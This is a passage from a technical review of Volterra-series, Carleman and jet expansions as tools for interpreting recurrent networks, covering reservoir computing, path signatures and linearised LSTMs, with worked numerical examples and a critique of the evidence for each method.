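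Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, used the method to measure interaction between words. They compute the contribution of two words together, subtract their separate contributions, and divide the size of the difference by the size of the joint contribution. Among word pairs the same distance apart in a sentence, those with a closer grammatical relationship generally interacted more. The measure depends on dividing credit correctly between a phrase and its interactions. The two parts of the decomposition added up to the model's output with a relative error below 0.00001, but Saphra and Lopez point out that this does not show whether the division is correct.

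## Rewriting a truncated expansion as a larger linear or bilinear system

A linear recurrence unrolls into a sum of paths because each new state is a fixed matrix times the old one, plus a term for the input. Adding products of the original coordinates to the state as new coordinates gives a truncated expansion almost the same form. This larger recurrence, called a lifted system, is linear in its enlarged state.

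### Carleman linearization

Carleman linearization is the standard way to build a lifted system. Take the scalar recurrence with no input or bias, and replace tanh with its cubic:

h_t = w h_{t-1} − (w³/3) h_{t-1}³

This isn't linear in h_{t-1}, but it is linear in h_{t-1} and h_{t-1}³ together. So treat the two as separate coordinates, y_1 and y_3. The new coordinate needs an update of its own, which comes from cubing the equation above:

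h_t³ = w³ h_{t-1}³ − w⁵ h_{t-1}⁵ + …

A coordinate for h⁵ would bring in h⁷, and so on without end. A third-order truncation drops everything above h³, which leaves

new y_1 = w y_1 − (w³/3) y_3

new y_3 = w³ y_3

With w = 0.5 and a starting state of 0.8, three steps of this system give 0.379, 0.187 and 0.093. The exact tanh states are 0.380, 0.188 and 0.094, while the first-order recurrence gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Most of the remaining error comes from y_3, which no longer equals the cube of the state. After one step, y_3 is 0.064, but the cube of the exact state is 0.055.

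### Adding the input

With an input x, the pre-activation is wh + x, and its powers mix h with x. The square of the state now matters too, so the lifted system needs three coordinates, y_1, y_2 and y_3, for h, h² and h³. Dropping every product of more than three factors, and counting h and x alike, gives these updates:

| New value of | Multiplier of y_1 | Multiplier of y_2 | Multiplier of y_3 | Added term |
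|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 | w(1 − x²) | −w²x | −w³/3 | x − x³/3 |
| y_2 | 2wx | w² | 0 | x² |
| y_3 | 3wx² | 3w²x | w³ | x³ |

Call the table of multipliers M(x) and the last column q(x). The update is then y_t = M(x_t) y_{t-1} + q(x_t). It is linear in the old state, but the matrix changes with the input. Unrolling it from a zero state gives

y_t = q(x_t) + M(x_t) q(x_{t-1}) + M(x_t) M(x_{t-1}) q(x_{t-2}) + …

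So path analysis works again. Each path starts when an input enters a coordinate, and at each later step it stays in its current coordinate or moves to another. With w = 0.5, for example, x_{t-1}² enters y_2, and the next step carries it to y_1 with the multiplier −0.25x_t. This path gives the whole coefficient of x_t x_{t-1}² in the earlier worked example. The coefficient of x_{t-1}³ was the sum of −0.042 and −0.167, which now come from two separate paths, the first entering through y_3 and the second through y_1.

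For three consecutive inputs, x_{t-2} enters y_1, x_{t-1} moves it to y_2, and x_t moves it back to y_1. The product of the three factors is 1 × 2w × (−w²) = −0.25, which is again the correct coefficient.

For two inputs of 0.4, the lifted system gives a state of 0.519 and the third-order Volterra series gives 0.517, while the exact value is 0.530. The two approximations differ because M(x_t) multiplies all of y_1 by −wx_t², including the part that is already third order, which produces a few of the fifth-order terms.

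A different choice of coordinates removes these extra terms. Let a be the first-order part of the state and c the third-order part. Then a, a², a³ and c also update linearly, with a matrix that depends on the input, and a + c is exactly the Volterra series truncated at third order.

A recurrence is bilinear if the input appears in it only to the first power, so that M(x) = A + xN for two fixed matrices A and N. Lifting a differential equation with an additive input gives this form, because the derivative of h² is 2h times the derivative of h. In discrete time, squaring the update also squares the input, so M(x) is a polynomial in x, and the recurrence is called state-affine.

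### The size of the lifted state

Lifting requires far more coordinates for a network with many hidden units than for the scalar example. At third order, a network with 64 hidden units needs 47,904 coordinates: 64 single coordinates, 2,080 distinct products of two and 45,760 distinct products of three. Counting duplicates such as h_1h_2 and h_2h_1 separately would raise the total to 266,304.

The matrix is larger still. In discrete time, the new value of a triple such as h_3h_17h_40 depends on every triple of old values, because each factor is a weighted sum over all 64 units. The block of the matrix that maps triples to triples therefore has about 2.1 billion entries, all computed from the 4,096 recurrent weights.

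Paths in the lifted system are also harder to interpret. In a linear network, a path runs from neuron to neuron. In the lifted system, about 96% of the coordinates are products of three neurons, so nearly all paths start from or pass through a product. One can't test such a path in the original network by switching off a single product, such as h_3h_17h_40, because it is zero only if one of its three neurons is zero, and zeroing a neuron changes many other products.

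### Truncation error

Most published error bounds for Carleman linearization concern differential equations. Much of the recent interest comes from quantum computing, where linear equations are far easier to handle than nonlinear ones. Liu, Kolden and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient quantum algorithm for dissipative nonlinear differential equations*, study

du/dt = F_2 (u ⊗ u) + F_1 u + F_0(t)

where u ⊗ u lists all products of two coordinates and F_0 is the input. Equations with higher powers can be brought into this form by adding variables. Let μ be the rate at which the linear part decays. The bounds depend on the ratio

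R = (‖F_2‖ ‖u(0)‖ + ‖F_0‖/‖u(0)‖) / μ

which compares the nonlinearity and the input with the decay. Without an input, if R < 1, truncating at order N causes an error of at most ‖u(0)‖ R^N at any time. With R = 0.5 and N = 3, that is an eighth of the initial state. If R is 1 or more, the order that their bound requires grows exponentially with time.

Liu and colleagues take μ from the eigenvalues of F_1. Their proof assumes that no state decays more slowly than this, which holds if the eigenvectors of F_1 are perpendicular but not in general, and the weights of recurrent networks rarely have this property. Li and An (2026), in *Fast-forwarding quantum algorithms for weakly nonlinear dissipative differential equations and beyond*, avoid the problem by requiring the linear part to shrink every state at a rate of at least μ at every moment. They also let all the coefficients vary with time,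 as they do when an input drives a network. After rescaling the state so that its size is below 2R/(1 + R), they bound the error by

(2NR/(1 − R)) × (2R/(1 + R))^N

This bound doesn't grow with time. For R = 0.1 and N = 3, the bound is 0.004 and the state has size up to 0.18. For R = 0.5 and the same N, the bound is 1.8, which is larger than the state, and reducing it to about 0.01 takes 20 orders.

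A network that starts at rest has u(0) = 0, which makes R infinite for any nonzero input. But Li and An's proof uses ‖u(0)‖ only to limit how large the state can become, so any larger number can replace it. The best choice turns the condition R < 1 into ‖F_0‖ ‖F_2‖ < μ²/4. The method is guaranteed to work when the input and the nonlinearity are weak compared with the decay.

For the scalar tanh recurrence without input, the lifted system of order N gives the order-N Taylor polynomial of h_t in the starting state. The substitution of imaginary numbers used earlier for the Volterra series shows that these polynomials converge at every time step if the starting state is below the positive solution of arctan(z) = wz. This limit is 2.33 for w = 0.5, so they converge from any state that a tanh unit can reach, but it falls to 0.41 for w = 0.95. The limit is much tighter for a sustained input. With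 w = 0.5, the Volterra series is guaranteed to converge only for inputs below 0.285.

A lifted system can still be useful beyond its guaranteed range. Li and An found numerically that Carleman linearization can converge for stronger nonlinearities than their theorem covers, and Liu and colleagues saw the same in a simulation of a fluid equation. In the scalar recurrence with w = 0.5 and a constant input of 0.5, the three-coordinate system settles at 0.548, which is closer to the exact state of 0.688 than the third-order Volterra series, which gives 0.333. But y_2, which should equal y_1², settles at 0.70 instead of 0.30. Comparing y_2 with y_1² detects this inconsistency with little computation.

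### A linear memory with a polynomial readout

Lifting needs truncation because each pass through tanh creates higher powers of the state. One can avoid this by keeping the memory linear and applying the nonlinearity only when reading it out:

s_t = A s_{t-1} + B x_t

output = p(s_t), where p is a polynomial

Boyd and Chua used this arrangement in their approximation theorem for systems with fading memory. They also gave an equivalent form with a bilinear memory and a linear readout. The scalar case shows how the two are related. If s_t = λs_{t-1} + x_t, then

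s_t² = λ² s_{t-1}² + 2λ x_t s_{t-1} + x_t²

The right-hand side contains no power of s above the second, and the update for s³ involves only s, s² and s³. The lifted system is therefore exact, and a cubic readout of s becomes a linear readout of three coordinates.

*Universal discrete-time reservoir computers with stochastic inputs and linear readouts* (Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2017) traces both forms to work in the 1970s on continuous signals of finite length. A proof for discrete-time sequences of unlimited length came well after Boyd and Chua's result, partly because some early attempts relied on an invalid assumption. Grigoryeva and Ortega prove that linear memories with polynomial readouts can approximate any discrete-time system with fading memory, and that state-affine systems with linear readouts can too. *Simple Cycle Reservoirs are Universal* (2023) shows that the linear memory can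 consist simply of units connected in rings.

Cuchiero and colleagues construct a state-affine recurrence that uses the same update for every system it approximates, with only the linear readout changing. Its state has (p + 1)^{l+1} coordinates, one for each product of the last l + 1 inputs, each raised to a power between 0 and p. With p = 3 and ten inputs, there are 1,048,576 coordinates, but only 286 of these products have order three or lower.

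To reduce this number, Cuchiero and colleagues multiply the state by a random matrix with far fewer rows than columns. Such a projection approximately preserves the distances between a given set of points. The smaller system is a state-affine recurrence with random coefficients, which helps explain why networks with random, untrained weights can work. However, the general error bound multiplies the distortion of the projection by a power of the original dimension, so guaranteeing a small error could require a large projected state. Each new coordinate is also a random mixture of products.

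### Next-generation reservoir computing

Reservoir computing methods, such as echo state networks, train only the readout of a recurrent system. *Next generation reservoir computing* (Gauthier, Bollt and colleagues, 2021) removes the recurrent network. The method stores the last few inputs, multiplies them together to form polynomial features, and fits a linear readout by least squares with a penalty on large weights. The stored inputs are a linear memory, so the method directly applies the arrangement above.

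They tested it on the Lorenz system. The model used 28 features, made up of a constant, the 6 values of three variables at two time steps, and the 21 products of two of those values, including squares. Training used 400 data points and took less than 10 milliseconds on one processor core. With its own predictions fed back as inputs, the model forecast the system well for about five Lyapunov times, where one Lyapunov time is roughly how long a small error takes to grow by a factor of 2.7. This is comparable to the performance of an optimised reservoir with hundreds or thousands of units. The model needed only two data points to start predicting, whereas a conventional reservoir may need thousands before the effect of its initial state fades.

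Their second test was an electronic circuit whose equations contain the hyperbolic sine. Truncating the Taylor series of this function noticeably changes the circuit's long-term behaviour, but a model with 6 linear and 56 cubic features predicted about as well as the Lorenz model. Like the fitted polynomials for tanh, the cubic features worked because least squares adapted their coefficients to the range of the data.

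Gauthier and colleagues describe the method as interpretable, and its 28 features are easier to inspect than a thousand random units, but the fitted weights don't reveal the Lorenz equations. The equations have seven terms, while the model has 84 weights, and the paper reports that many sizeable weights belong to products that aren't in the equations. Gauthier and colleagues say this is because the equations give instantaneous rates of change, while the model predicts a whole time step.

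Correlated features probably also contribute. Two successive measurements of the Lorenz system are nearly equal, so moving weight from a feature to its delayed copy doesn't change the predictions much. *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing* (2026) points out that polynomial features built from the same delayed inputs depend on one another.

Later variants give up explicit polynomials to avoid listing so many products. *Next-Generation Reservoir Computing for Dynamical Inference* (2025) uses pseudorandom nonlinear functions of the delayed inputs, which lets the user choose the number of features freely. *Optical next generation reservoir computing* sends the delayed inputs through a light-scattering material, which generates polynomial features physically. This system needed less training data and forecast better than earlier optical reservoirs of this kind, but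 it does not give the individual products explicitly.

### The Volterra reservoir kernel

Gonon, Grigoryeva and Ortega introduced the Volterra reservoir kernel, which extends the polynomial regression kernel (1 + x·x')^p to all orders and all past inputs.

Let z and z' be two histories with latest inputs z_0 and z'_0, and let Tz and Tz' be the same histories without those inputs. Then

K(z, z') = 1 + λ² K(Tz, Tz') / (1 − θ² z_0·z'_0)

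where λ and θ are positive constants, small enough for the recursion to converge. The fraction is the source of the high orders, since 1/(1 − θ²ab) = 1 + θ²ab + θ⁴a²b² + …, which contains every power of a matched with the same power of b. Each step of the recursion multiplies in all the powers of one more pair of inputs.

For example, if λ² = 0.5 and θ² = 0.25, two histories that contain only zeros have a similarity of 2, the solution of K = 1 + 0.5K. If both histories then end with two inputs of 1, the first pair of inputs raises the similarity to 1 + 0.5 × 2/0.75 = 2.33, and the second raises it to 2.56. If one history ends with −1 and 1 instead, the similarity is 2.20. Each two-input calculation takes two divisions, although it covers infinitely many products.

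*Infinite-dimensional next-generation reservoir computing* compares three methods on three tasks. The first two are to forecast the Lorenz system and the Mackey–Glass equation, which describes a quantity that depends on its own delayed value. For these, the table gives the number of Lyapunov times before the forecast was off by 20%. The third is to predict how the returns of 15 assets vary together in a financial model, and for this the table gives the share of the variance explained.

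| Task | Explicit products | Polynomial kernel | Volterra kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz | 7.2 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Mackey–Glass | 0.3 | 7.0 | 8.3 |
| Asset returns | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

On Mackey–Glass, the explicit products and the polynomial kernel would give the same answer with the same lags, order and penalty, so the large gap between them must come from their settings. The equation has a delay of 17 steps, and the polynomial kernel used 17 lags, but the explicit model used only four. Its search covered fewer settings because listing many products takes a lot of computation. The polynomial kernel's model corresponds to 5,985 features, compared with 126 for the explicit one, so the kernel helps here by making long memories practical to compute. The Volterra kernel's advantage on the financial task is more informative about high orders and long lags, because neither of the other methods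 did well there with their chosen settings.

The Volterra kernel is much less helpful for identifying which products of inputs matter. For scalar inputs, expanding the recursion shows that the kernel weights a product of n inputs, the oldest from L steps back, in proportion to θ^{2n} λ^{2L}. In the Mackey–Glass experiment, each additional factor reduced this weight to 9% of its previous value, and each additional step back reduced it to 74%. When several polynomials fit the data about equally well, regression with this kernel therefore favors the one with lower orders and shorter lags. This bias is reasonable for prediction, but it means that the fitted coefficients partly reflect the kernel's weighting rather than the system.

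As with the polynomial kernel, one can calculate the coefficient of any chosen product. But the regression does not identify the largest coefficients, so finding them would mean going through the products one at a time, which the kernel was designed to avoid.

### Path signatures

Path signatures summarise a history by the order in which its coordinates changed. Think of the inputs as points on a continuous path X with d coordinates. A signature term of order k is

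∫ dX^{i_1}(u_1) … dX^{i_k}(u_k), over all times u_1 < u_2 < … < u_k

The first-order terms are the total changes in each coordinate. If a path moves one unit right and then one unit up, the second-order term for "right, then up" is 1 and the term for "up, then right" is 0. If the path moves up first, these two values swap, but the first-order terms stay the same.

The signature of two joined path segments is the product of their signatures (Chen's formula). One can therefore update the signature with each new input without returning to the old ones. Each coordinate of the new signature is a sum of old coordinates multiplied by powers of the latest change, so the signature truncated at any order is the state of a state-affine recurrence.

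*Framing RNN as a kernel method* applies signatures to networks that change their state by only a small amount at each step:

h_{j+1} = h_j + (1/T) f(h_j, x_{j+1})

Over T steps, this recurrence differs from the solution of a differential equation by an error proportional to 1/T. Under suitable conditions, that solution is a linear function of the signature of the inputs, with time added as an extra coordinate. The coefficients come from repeated derivatives of f, much as Volterra kernels come from the derivatives of tanh. The inner product of two signatures measures the similarity of two histories, and such a network becomes a linear predictor based on that similarity.

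The conditions are strict. If f is a tanh layer, the combined size of its recurrent and input weights (the root of their summed squares) must be below (1 − L)/(8a²d), where L is a limit on the length of the input path, d is the number of coordinates, and a limits the growth of the derivatives. The proof uses a = 4 for tanh, so even for a single input coordinate the combined size must be below 1/128. A smaller a would work, because the Taylor coefficients of tanh never exceed 1 in size around any real point. Using a = 1 raises the bound to 1/8, which would still exclude most trained networks. However, the condition is only sufficient, so the expansion may converge for larger weights.

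The number of signature terms does not depend on the length of the sequence. With one input coordinate and time, there are always 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 terms up to third order. Each term has a fairly clear meaning, such as "the first coordinate rose before the second", but it adds up the contributions from all pairs or triples of moments at which this happened. Expressing an interaction between the inputs from one and four steps ago requires combining many terms of high order in the time coordinate. A short list of signature terms is therefore better at describing a general tendency than at identifying particular inputs.

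## Experiments with truncated expansions

The convergence theorems and error bounds cover only small inputs or small weights, and many trained networks do not meet these conditions. Researchers have therefore tested truncated expansions on working networks. Some replaced tanh with a polynomial and checked whether the network could still do its task. Others expanded a trained network around states it visits and compared the approximation with the original.

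### Taylor polynomials in place of tanh

*Exploring Transfer Function Nonlinearity in Echo State Networks* (Goudarzi, Shabani and Stefanovic, 2015) reports the most direct test, which replaced tanh in echo state networks with the first m terms of its Taylor series at zero. With m = 1 the network is linear. With m = 2 each unit computes u − u³/3, and m = 3 adds 2u⁵/15. The paper calls m = 2 a second-order or quadratic approximation, but it is a cubic polynomial with no quadratic term.

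The networks had four tasks. In the memory task, the readout had to reproduce the input from some number of steps earlier, for every delay from 1 to 100. In the cubic task, it had to reproduce (5x³ − 3x)/2, where x is again an earlier input. The score in both was the squared correlation with the target, summed over delays. The third task was to predict the chaotic Mackey–Glass series. The fourth, NARMA-10, was to reproduce a sequence y that follows

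y_t = 0.3y_{t-1} + 0.05y_{t-1}(y_{t-1} + … + y_{t-10}) + 1.5x_{t-1}x_{t-10} + 0.1

For three of the tasks, Goudarzi and colleagues used a ring, in which each unit feeds only the next and all recurrent weights are equal. The ring could not do the cubic task, so they used a random symmetric weight matrix for that one. Each input weight was v or −v, chosen at random, with v between 0.00001 and 0.35. They trained the readout on 2,000 steps, tested it on another 2,000, and averaged the results over ten runs.

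| Task | Units | Largest eigenvalue (magnitude) | Input range | v above which nonlinearity mattered | Effect of terms beyond the cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 50 | 0.9 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.05 | None |
| Cubic target | 50 | 0.1 | −1 to 1 | 0.001 | None |
| Mackey–Glass | 500 | 0.9 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.00075 | None |
| NARMA-10 | 100 | 0.8 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.01 | Unclear |

On the first three tasks, adding the cubic term changed the score once v was large enough, and adding more terms did not change it further. On NARMA-10, the scores varied too much between runs to tell whether more terms helped. The paper's introduction nevertheless cites all four tasks as evidence that m = 2 is enough.

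This result is less surprising given how small the states were. Goudarzi and colleagues chose v and the input range to keep every state below 1 in magnitude, well inside the radius of convergence, which is π/2 (they give it as π). Most states must have been much smaller. In the memory task with v = 0.1, the pre-activations have a standard deviation of about 0.07. At that size, the cubic term is 0.15% of the linear term, and the fifth-order term is about 570 times smaller than the cubic term. Small inputs were still a sensible choice for these tasks, since in a separate sweep of v from 0.1 to 1, tanh networks scored best on all four tasks at the lowest values of v.

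Small terms can still matter, because the simulated states contain no noise and the readout can amplify tiny differences between units. In the cubic task, nonlinearity began to affect the score at v = 0.001, where the cubic term is less than a millionth of the state. At v = 0.1 the fifth-order term is a larger fraction of the state than that, so its size alone can't explain why it had no effect. It probably had no effect because the target is a cubic function of one input, so third-order terms are enough for the readout to fit it. A fifth-order target would be a harder test of the truncation.

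The networks also had no bias, so their even-order kernels around zero input are zero. Goudarzi and colleagues left out even-order targets for this reason. They note that a bias changes the nonlinear capacity drastically, although it did not improve their Mackey–Glass predictions. NARMA-10, however, requires a product of two inputs, x_{t-1}x_{t-10}. A network without a bias can form this product only because the NARMA-10 inputs average 0.25, which moves the operating point slightly away from zero. With v = 0.1, the second-order Taylor coefficient of a typical unit is about 0.04 in magnitude, a tenth of its maximum. This weak second-order term may be one reason the NARMA-10 results were hard to interpret.

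Goudarzi and colleagues trained a new readout for every m, so the networks with m = 2 and with tanh scored equally using different readout weights. The two networks' states may have differed in ways that the new weights corrected. The experiment also does not truncate the Volterra series at third order, because cubic units in a recurrence still produce higher-order terms.

### Linear models of trained networks

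The first expansions of trained networks were first-order. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) proposed linearising a network around its fixed points, where the state stands still, and its slow points, where the state moves very slowly. They wrote the network as a differential equation, dh/dt = F(h), and searched numerically for states that minimise |F(h)|²/2. For a deviation δ from such a state, a linear description is reasonable if the first-order term is larger than both the constant F(h) and the second-order term. At a fixed point the constant is zero, so δ only has to be small enough. At a slow point, δ must also be large enough for the linear term to exceed the constant.

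In Sussillo and Barak's first large example, a network of 1,000 units had to store three bits, each of which an input pulse could set to 1 or −1. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of bits, and 16 were saddles, stable in every direction except one. As they gradually increased the size of one pulse, the state passed closer to a saddle until it switched to the new memory. Each linear model describes the motion near one fixed point, but none describes the whole transition between memories.

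The second example was a network of 200 units that produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, selected by a constant input. For each input, the network had a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation with exactly two unstable directions. The linear model around that point predicted the frequency well, although the state never came near the point. The linear model cannot account for the amplitude, because an unstable linear oscillation grows forever. The nonlinear terms must limit the growth.

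*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* then applied the approach to language by linearising networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, about 500 approximate fixed points lay along a curve. Positive and negative words pushed the state in opposite directions along it, so the position on the curve kept a running total. The slowest direction of the linear model took about 1,000 words to decay, compared with an average review length of about 175 words. This simple account of the main computation held for four architectures and three datasets with few exceptions. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) uses the same picture for classifiers with more categories. With N classes, the stable states form a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, such as a triangle for three classes.

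The linear model predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10% of the whole state's size, using the nearest fixed point and starting from the true state each time. Since the state moves little at most steps, predicting no change might also have given a fairly small error.

Over many steps the errors accumulated, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. The slowly decaying direction that preserves evidence also preserves errors. With a decay time of 1,000 words, a constant error in that direction would grow to about 160 times its one-step size over a 175-word review, and independent random errors would grow to about 12 times. The linearised LSTM failed because its coefficients were slightly wrong for the states it reached. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the task itself requires little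 nonlinearity.

The linear model also leaves out interactions such as negation, which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo added for a GRU by letting its sensitivity to the next word depend on the current state. If J(h) is the matrix that gives the first-order effect of the next word in state h, their model is

J(h) ≈ J(h*) + Σ_p [m_p · (h − h*)] A_p

where h* is a point on the curve of fixed points. Each vector m_p picks out one direction in which a modifier such as "not" can shift the state, and the matrix A_p describes how that shift changes the effect of every possible next word. The correction multiplies a state deviation by an input, as the second-order terms of a GRU do.

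One such term captured 83% of the variation in J across the modifier words, two captured 96%, and three captured 98%, so most of the interaction has a simple form. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo fitted the vectors and matrices to the network's measured sensitivities instead of calculating them from Taylor coefficients, and they used the true shift h − h*. The percentages therefore support a model that is linear in the shifted state, but not necessarily a second-order Volterra series.

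By contrast, the plain recurrent network in the same study hardly changed its response to "awesome" after "not" or "extremely". Shuffling the words did not reduce its accuracy much, and its accuracy on Yelp was 92.96%, below the 93.57% of a model that ignores word order. A recurrence without gates can have second-order kernels if it has a bias, but this trained network evidently did not use them much.

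### A second-order effect of noise

Sometimes the first-order term is exactly zero on average, so any average effect must come from higher orders. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) studied such a case in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*. They trained recurrent networks, with Gaussian noise as the only input, to produce sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model. Such a model jumps at random between a few hidden states, each with its own output probabilities. The networks they analysed in detail had 150 ReLU units and 100 noise inputs.

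The state of a trained network settled at a single fixed point without noise, but circulated around a closed orbit when noise was added. It stayed for a while in one region of the orbit, then moved quickly to another where different outputs were likely. The orbit's radius grew in proportion to the noise variance.

A first-order expansion around the fixed point does not predict this growth. Each noise input is as likely to be positive as negative, so its linear effects average to zero. The second-order term contains squares, which do not. In the notation of the tanh recurrence, the average second-order part of the state follows

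E[h_t^{(2)}] = A E[h_{t-1}^{(2)}] + D_2 E[(u_t^{(1)})²]

In the earlier scalar example with w = 0.5 and a resting pre-activation of 0.5, noise with variance σ² lowers the average state by about 0.71σ². Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers it by 0.007, and doubling the standard deviation quadruples the shift. With no bias and zero average input, the shift is zero.

Torre and colleagues derived an equation of this kind, based on Lim's perturbation theory for noisy networks, but it does not suit ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. They replaced the true second-order term with half the square of the first-order deviation in every unit whose pre-activation was below zero. They then propagated this through the recurrent weights for ten steps and averaged it over 100 runs. The substitute is not a Taylor term, but it is reasonable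 because it singles out the units that noise could push across the threshold.

The resulting vector became large during training at about the time the orbit appeared, and it grew in proportion to the noise variance. This proportionality is weaker evidence than it seems, because it follows automatically from squaring a first-order deviation. A real ReLU unit can depart from it. If the unit's pre-activation is exactly zero without noise, adding noise with standard deviation s raises its average output by 0.4s, so quadrupling the variance only doubles the effect.

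Some of the vector's largest entries belonged to six "kick neurons", which become active just as the state leaves one region for another. The second-order analysis thus gives a plausible reason why zero-mean noise can push the network consistently in one direction, and it suggests which units are involved. However, it gives only an average displacement from the fixed point, not an orbit. Torre and colleagues relied on simulations from many starting states and on the recurrent weights to study the timing of the switches and the path between regions.

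### Jet expansions

The expansions above use one centre, or the nearest of several. Jet expansions use several centres at once to separate the paths through a network. A jet is a truncated Taylor polynomial treated as a function of both its centre and the point where it is evaluated. Chen and colleagues introduced jet expansions in 2024 for residual networks, in which each block adds its output to a running sum. *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version with more analysis of the errors.

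Suppose that a block applies a nonlinear function f to a sum x_1 + x_2. One can write f(x_1 + x_2) approximately as

w_1 J_1(x_1 + x_2) + w_2 J_2(x_1 + x_2)

where J_1 is the Taylor polynomial of f centred at x_1, J_2 is the one centred at x_2, and the weights w_1 and w_2 are non-negative and add up to 1. If both polynomials were exact, any such weights would give the right answer. Each part of the sum now has a term of its own, which the next block can treat as a separate input.

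The algorithm repeats this through the whole network, starting with two terms, the encoded input and the output of the first block. At each later block, it expands the block's function around every term in the list and adds the results to the list. This doubles the list each time, so after L blocks there are 2^L terms, one for each path. A last expansion takes them through the decoder (the final normalisation and matrix that produce the logits). The remainder is the original output minus the sum of the resulting terms.

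For the two-step tanh recurrence with w = 0.8 and both inputs equal to 1, the two parts of the second pre-activation are 0.609 and 1, and the exact state is 0.923. These are the results with equal weights:

| Order of the polynomials | Centred at 0.609 | Centred at 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.544 | 0.762 | 0.653 |
| 1 | 1.248 | 1.017 | 1.133 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.899 | 0.882 |
| 3 | 0.838 | 0.922 | 0.880 |

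At order zero, each term depends on only one input, and the average is half the sum of the inputs' separate effects. From order one upwards, both polynomials take the whole pre-activation as their argument, so the term centred on the first input also depends on the second. A jet path therefore shows where the centre came from but, unlike a Volterra term, doesn't isolate a particular product of inputs.

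Chen and colleagues warn that the remainder need not vanish as the order rises. Each centre is only one part of the sum, and it differs from the whole by the sum of the other parts, which adding terms does not reduce. If the second input above were 3, the first centre would be 3 away from the pre-activation, beyond its radius of convergence of about 1.69, and higher orders would make its polynomial less accurate. One could then put all the weight on the other centre, but this would lose the first input's path. The freedom to choose weights also makes a first-order expansion exact for networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU, because the weights can select whichever centre lies on the correct side of the kink, though they then depend on the input.

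Chen and colleagues present jet expansions as a way to rewrite a network for inspection and do not promise a close approximation. They compared the expansion's logits with the model's on 100 sentences, for two sizes of GPT-2 and for GPT-Neo 2.7B. The cosine similarity was mostly between 0.85 and 1, where 1 means the two lists of logits are proportional. For one sentence it was 0.993, and the expansion and the model had the same most likely next token at every position.

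These figures come from expanding only the decoder. The model computed all of its blocks exactly, and the expansion then separated their contributions to the logits, so the figures do not measure how well 2^L polynomial paths would reproduce the model. For some expansions, Chen and colleagues also adjusted the weights for each input to reduce the remainder, which makes good agreement easier to reach.

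Cosine similarity can also overstate how closely two sets of predictions agree. Halving every logit makes the model's probabilities more even, yet the cosine similarity between the original and halved logits is 1. Adding the same large constant to every logit in both sets brings their similarity closer to 1 without changing either set of predictions.

Chen and colleagues expect a large remainder for single paths. They listed the next tokens that a component favours after each token by using paths that bypass attention, without running the model on any text. For example, one path in OLMo-7B favoured adding "-ing" to a word. Removing the components identified this way lowered the relevant logits, by 0.58 to 14.61 for the feedforward layers. A path can therefore identify an important component even if the path accounts for only a small part of the output.

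### Reusing one block at every step

Chen and colleagues tested transformers, and their method would work differently in a recurrent network. A plain tanh recurrence has no residual connection, so each new state replaces the old one. Expanding each step around the present input and every term already in the state adds one term per step, so t steps give t paths, one for each input. A linear recurrence has the same number of paths, but in the tanh recurrence each path also depends on the other inputs when the expansion is of order one or higher.

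A recurrence that adds its update to the old state has a skip path. Each step then keeps the existing paths, extends a copy of each through the update, and adds one path for the new input, which gives 2^t − 1 paths after t steps. GPT-Neo 2.7B has 32 blocks, but a recurrent network may run for hundreds of steps, and 100 steps would give about 10^30 paths.

The weights also become harder to choose. Even the plain recurrence needs t weights at step t, for a total of 5,050 over 100 steps. The jet centres also move with the inputs, so the coefficients apply to only one input sequence, as in the moving-centre expansions of a tanh network.

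Errors also behave differently in a recurrence than in a transformer. Transformer blocks have different weights, so when one block introduces an error, the next applies a different function to it. A recurrence applies the same approximate function at every step, so it can introduce nearly the same error each time. If that error lies in a direction that the network preserves from step to step, it accumulates, as it did in the linearised LSTM.

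### Task scores, outputs and states

A task score is weak evidence about mechanism, because very different systems can get the same score. The linear model that came close to the LSTM's accuracy was built without the LSTM's weights, while the linearised LSTM, which was derived from those weights, did much worse. Scoring higher than the original network also indicates a mismatch. On IMDB film reviews, the word-counting model that Maheswaranathan and Sussillo extended with modifier effects reached 90.75%, compared with 89.63% for the GRU, so the two must differ on a fair number of reviews, however well the model describes the GRU's treatment of "not".

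Comparing outputs input by input is a stricter test, since the approximation must also reproduce the network's mistakes. However, it does not test the intermediate steps, and outputs can be close even when the errors in the interactions are larger, as in the earlier example with two inputs of 0.4.

Comparing state trajectories gives better evidence. If the expansion restarts from the network's true state at every step, the comparison tests whether it approximates the update at the states the network visits, which may be enough for a claim about the effect of a single word. A claim that the expansion can replace the network requires running the expansion on its own earlier states, and the linearised LSTM failed that test. Sensitivities, such as those behind the 98% figure for the GRU, give even more direct evidence about interactions, because they measure how one input changes the effect of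 another.

Goudarzi and colleagues could have obtained stronger evidence by training the readout on the tanh network and then switching the units to u − u³/3 without retraining the readout. The outputs would stay the same only if the cubic network's states matched the tanh network's in every respect that the readout uses. If the readout weights amplified tiny differences, this would be a demanding test even for small inputs.

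Matching the network's states would still not show which terms the network depends on. Showing that requires an intervention, such as when Torre and colleagues silenced the kick neurons and the network stopped switching between regions.

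## Whether a truncated expansion can serve as a circuit

A researcher who offers a truncated Volterra series as a circuit has to defend four premises:

- The truncated series matches the network on the inputs of interest.
- A few terms account for most of the output.
- Each of those terms corresponds to something one can change in the network.
- The series still predicts what the network does after such a change.

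A mere summary of the network's behaviour could satisfy the first two. The other two concern mechanism, and they are harder to satisfy.

### Agreement on a stated range of inputs

A truncated expansion often matches the recurrence well for small inputs, and the gain bound sometimes guarantees this. Beyond the radius of convergence, the bound gives no guarantee, and errors can build up over many steps, as they did in the linearised LSTM.

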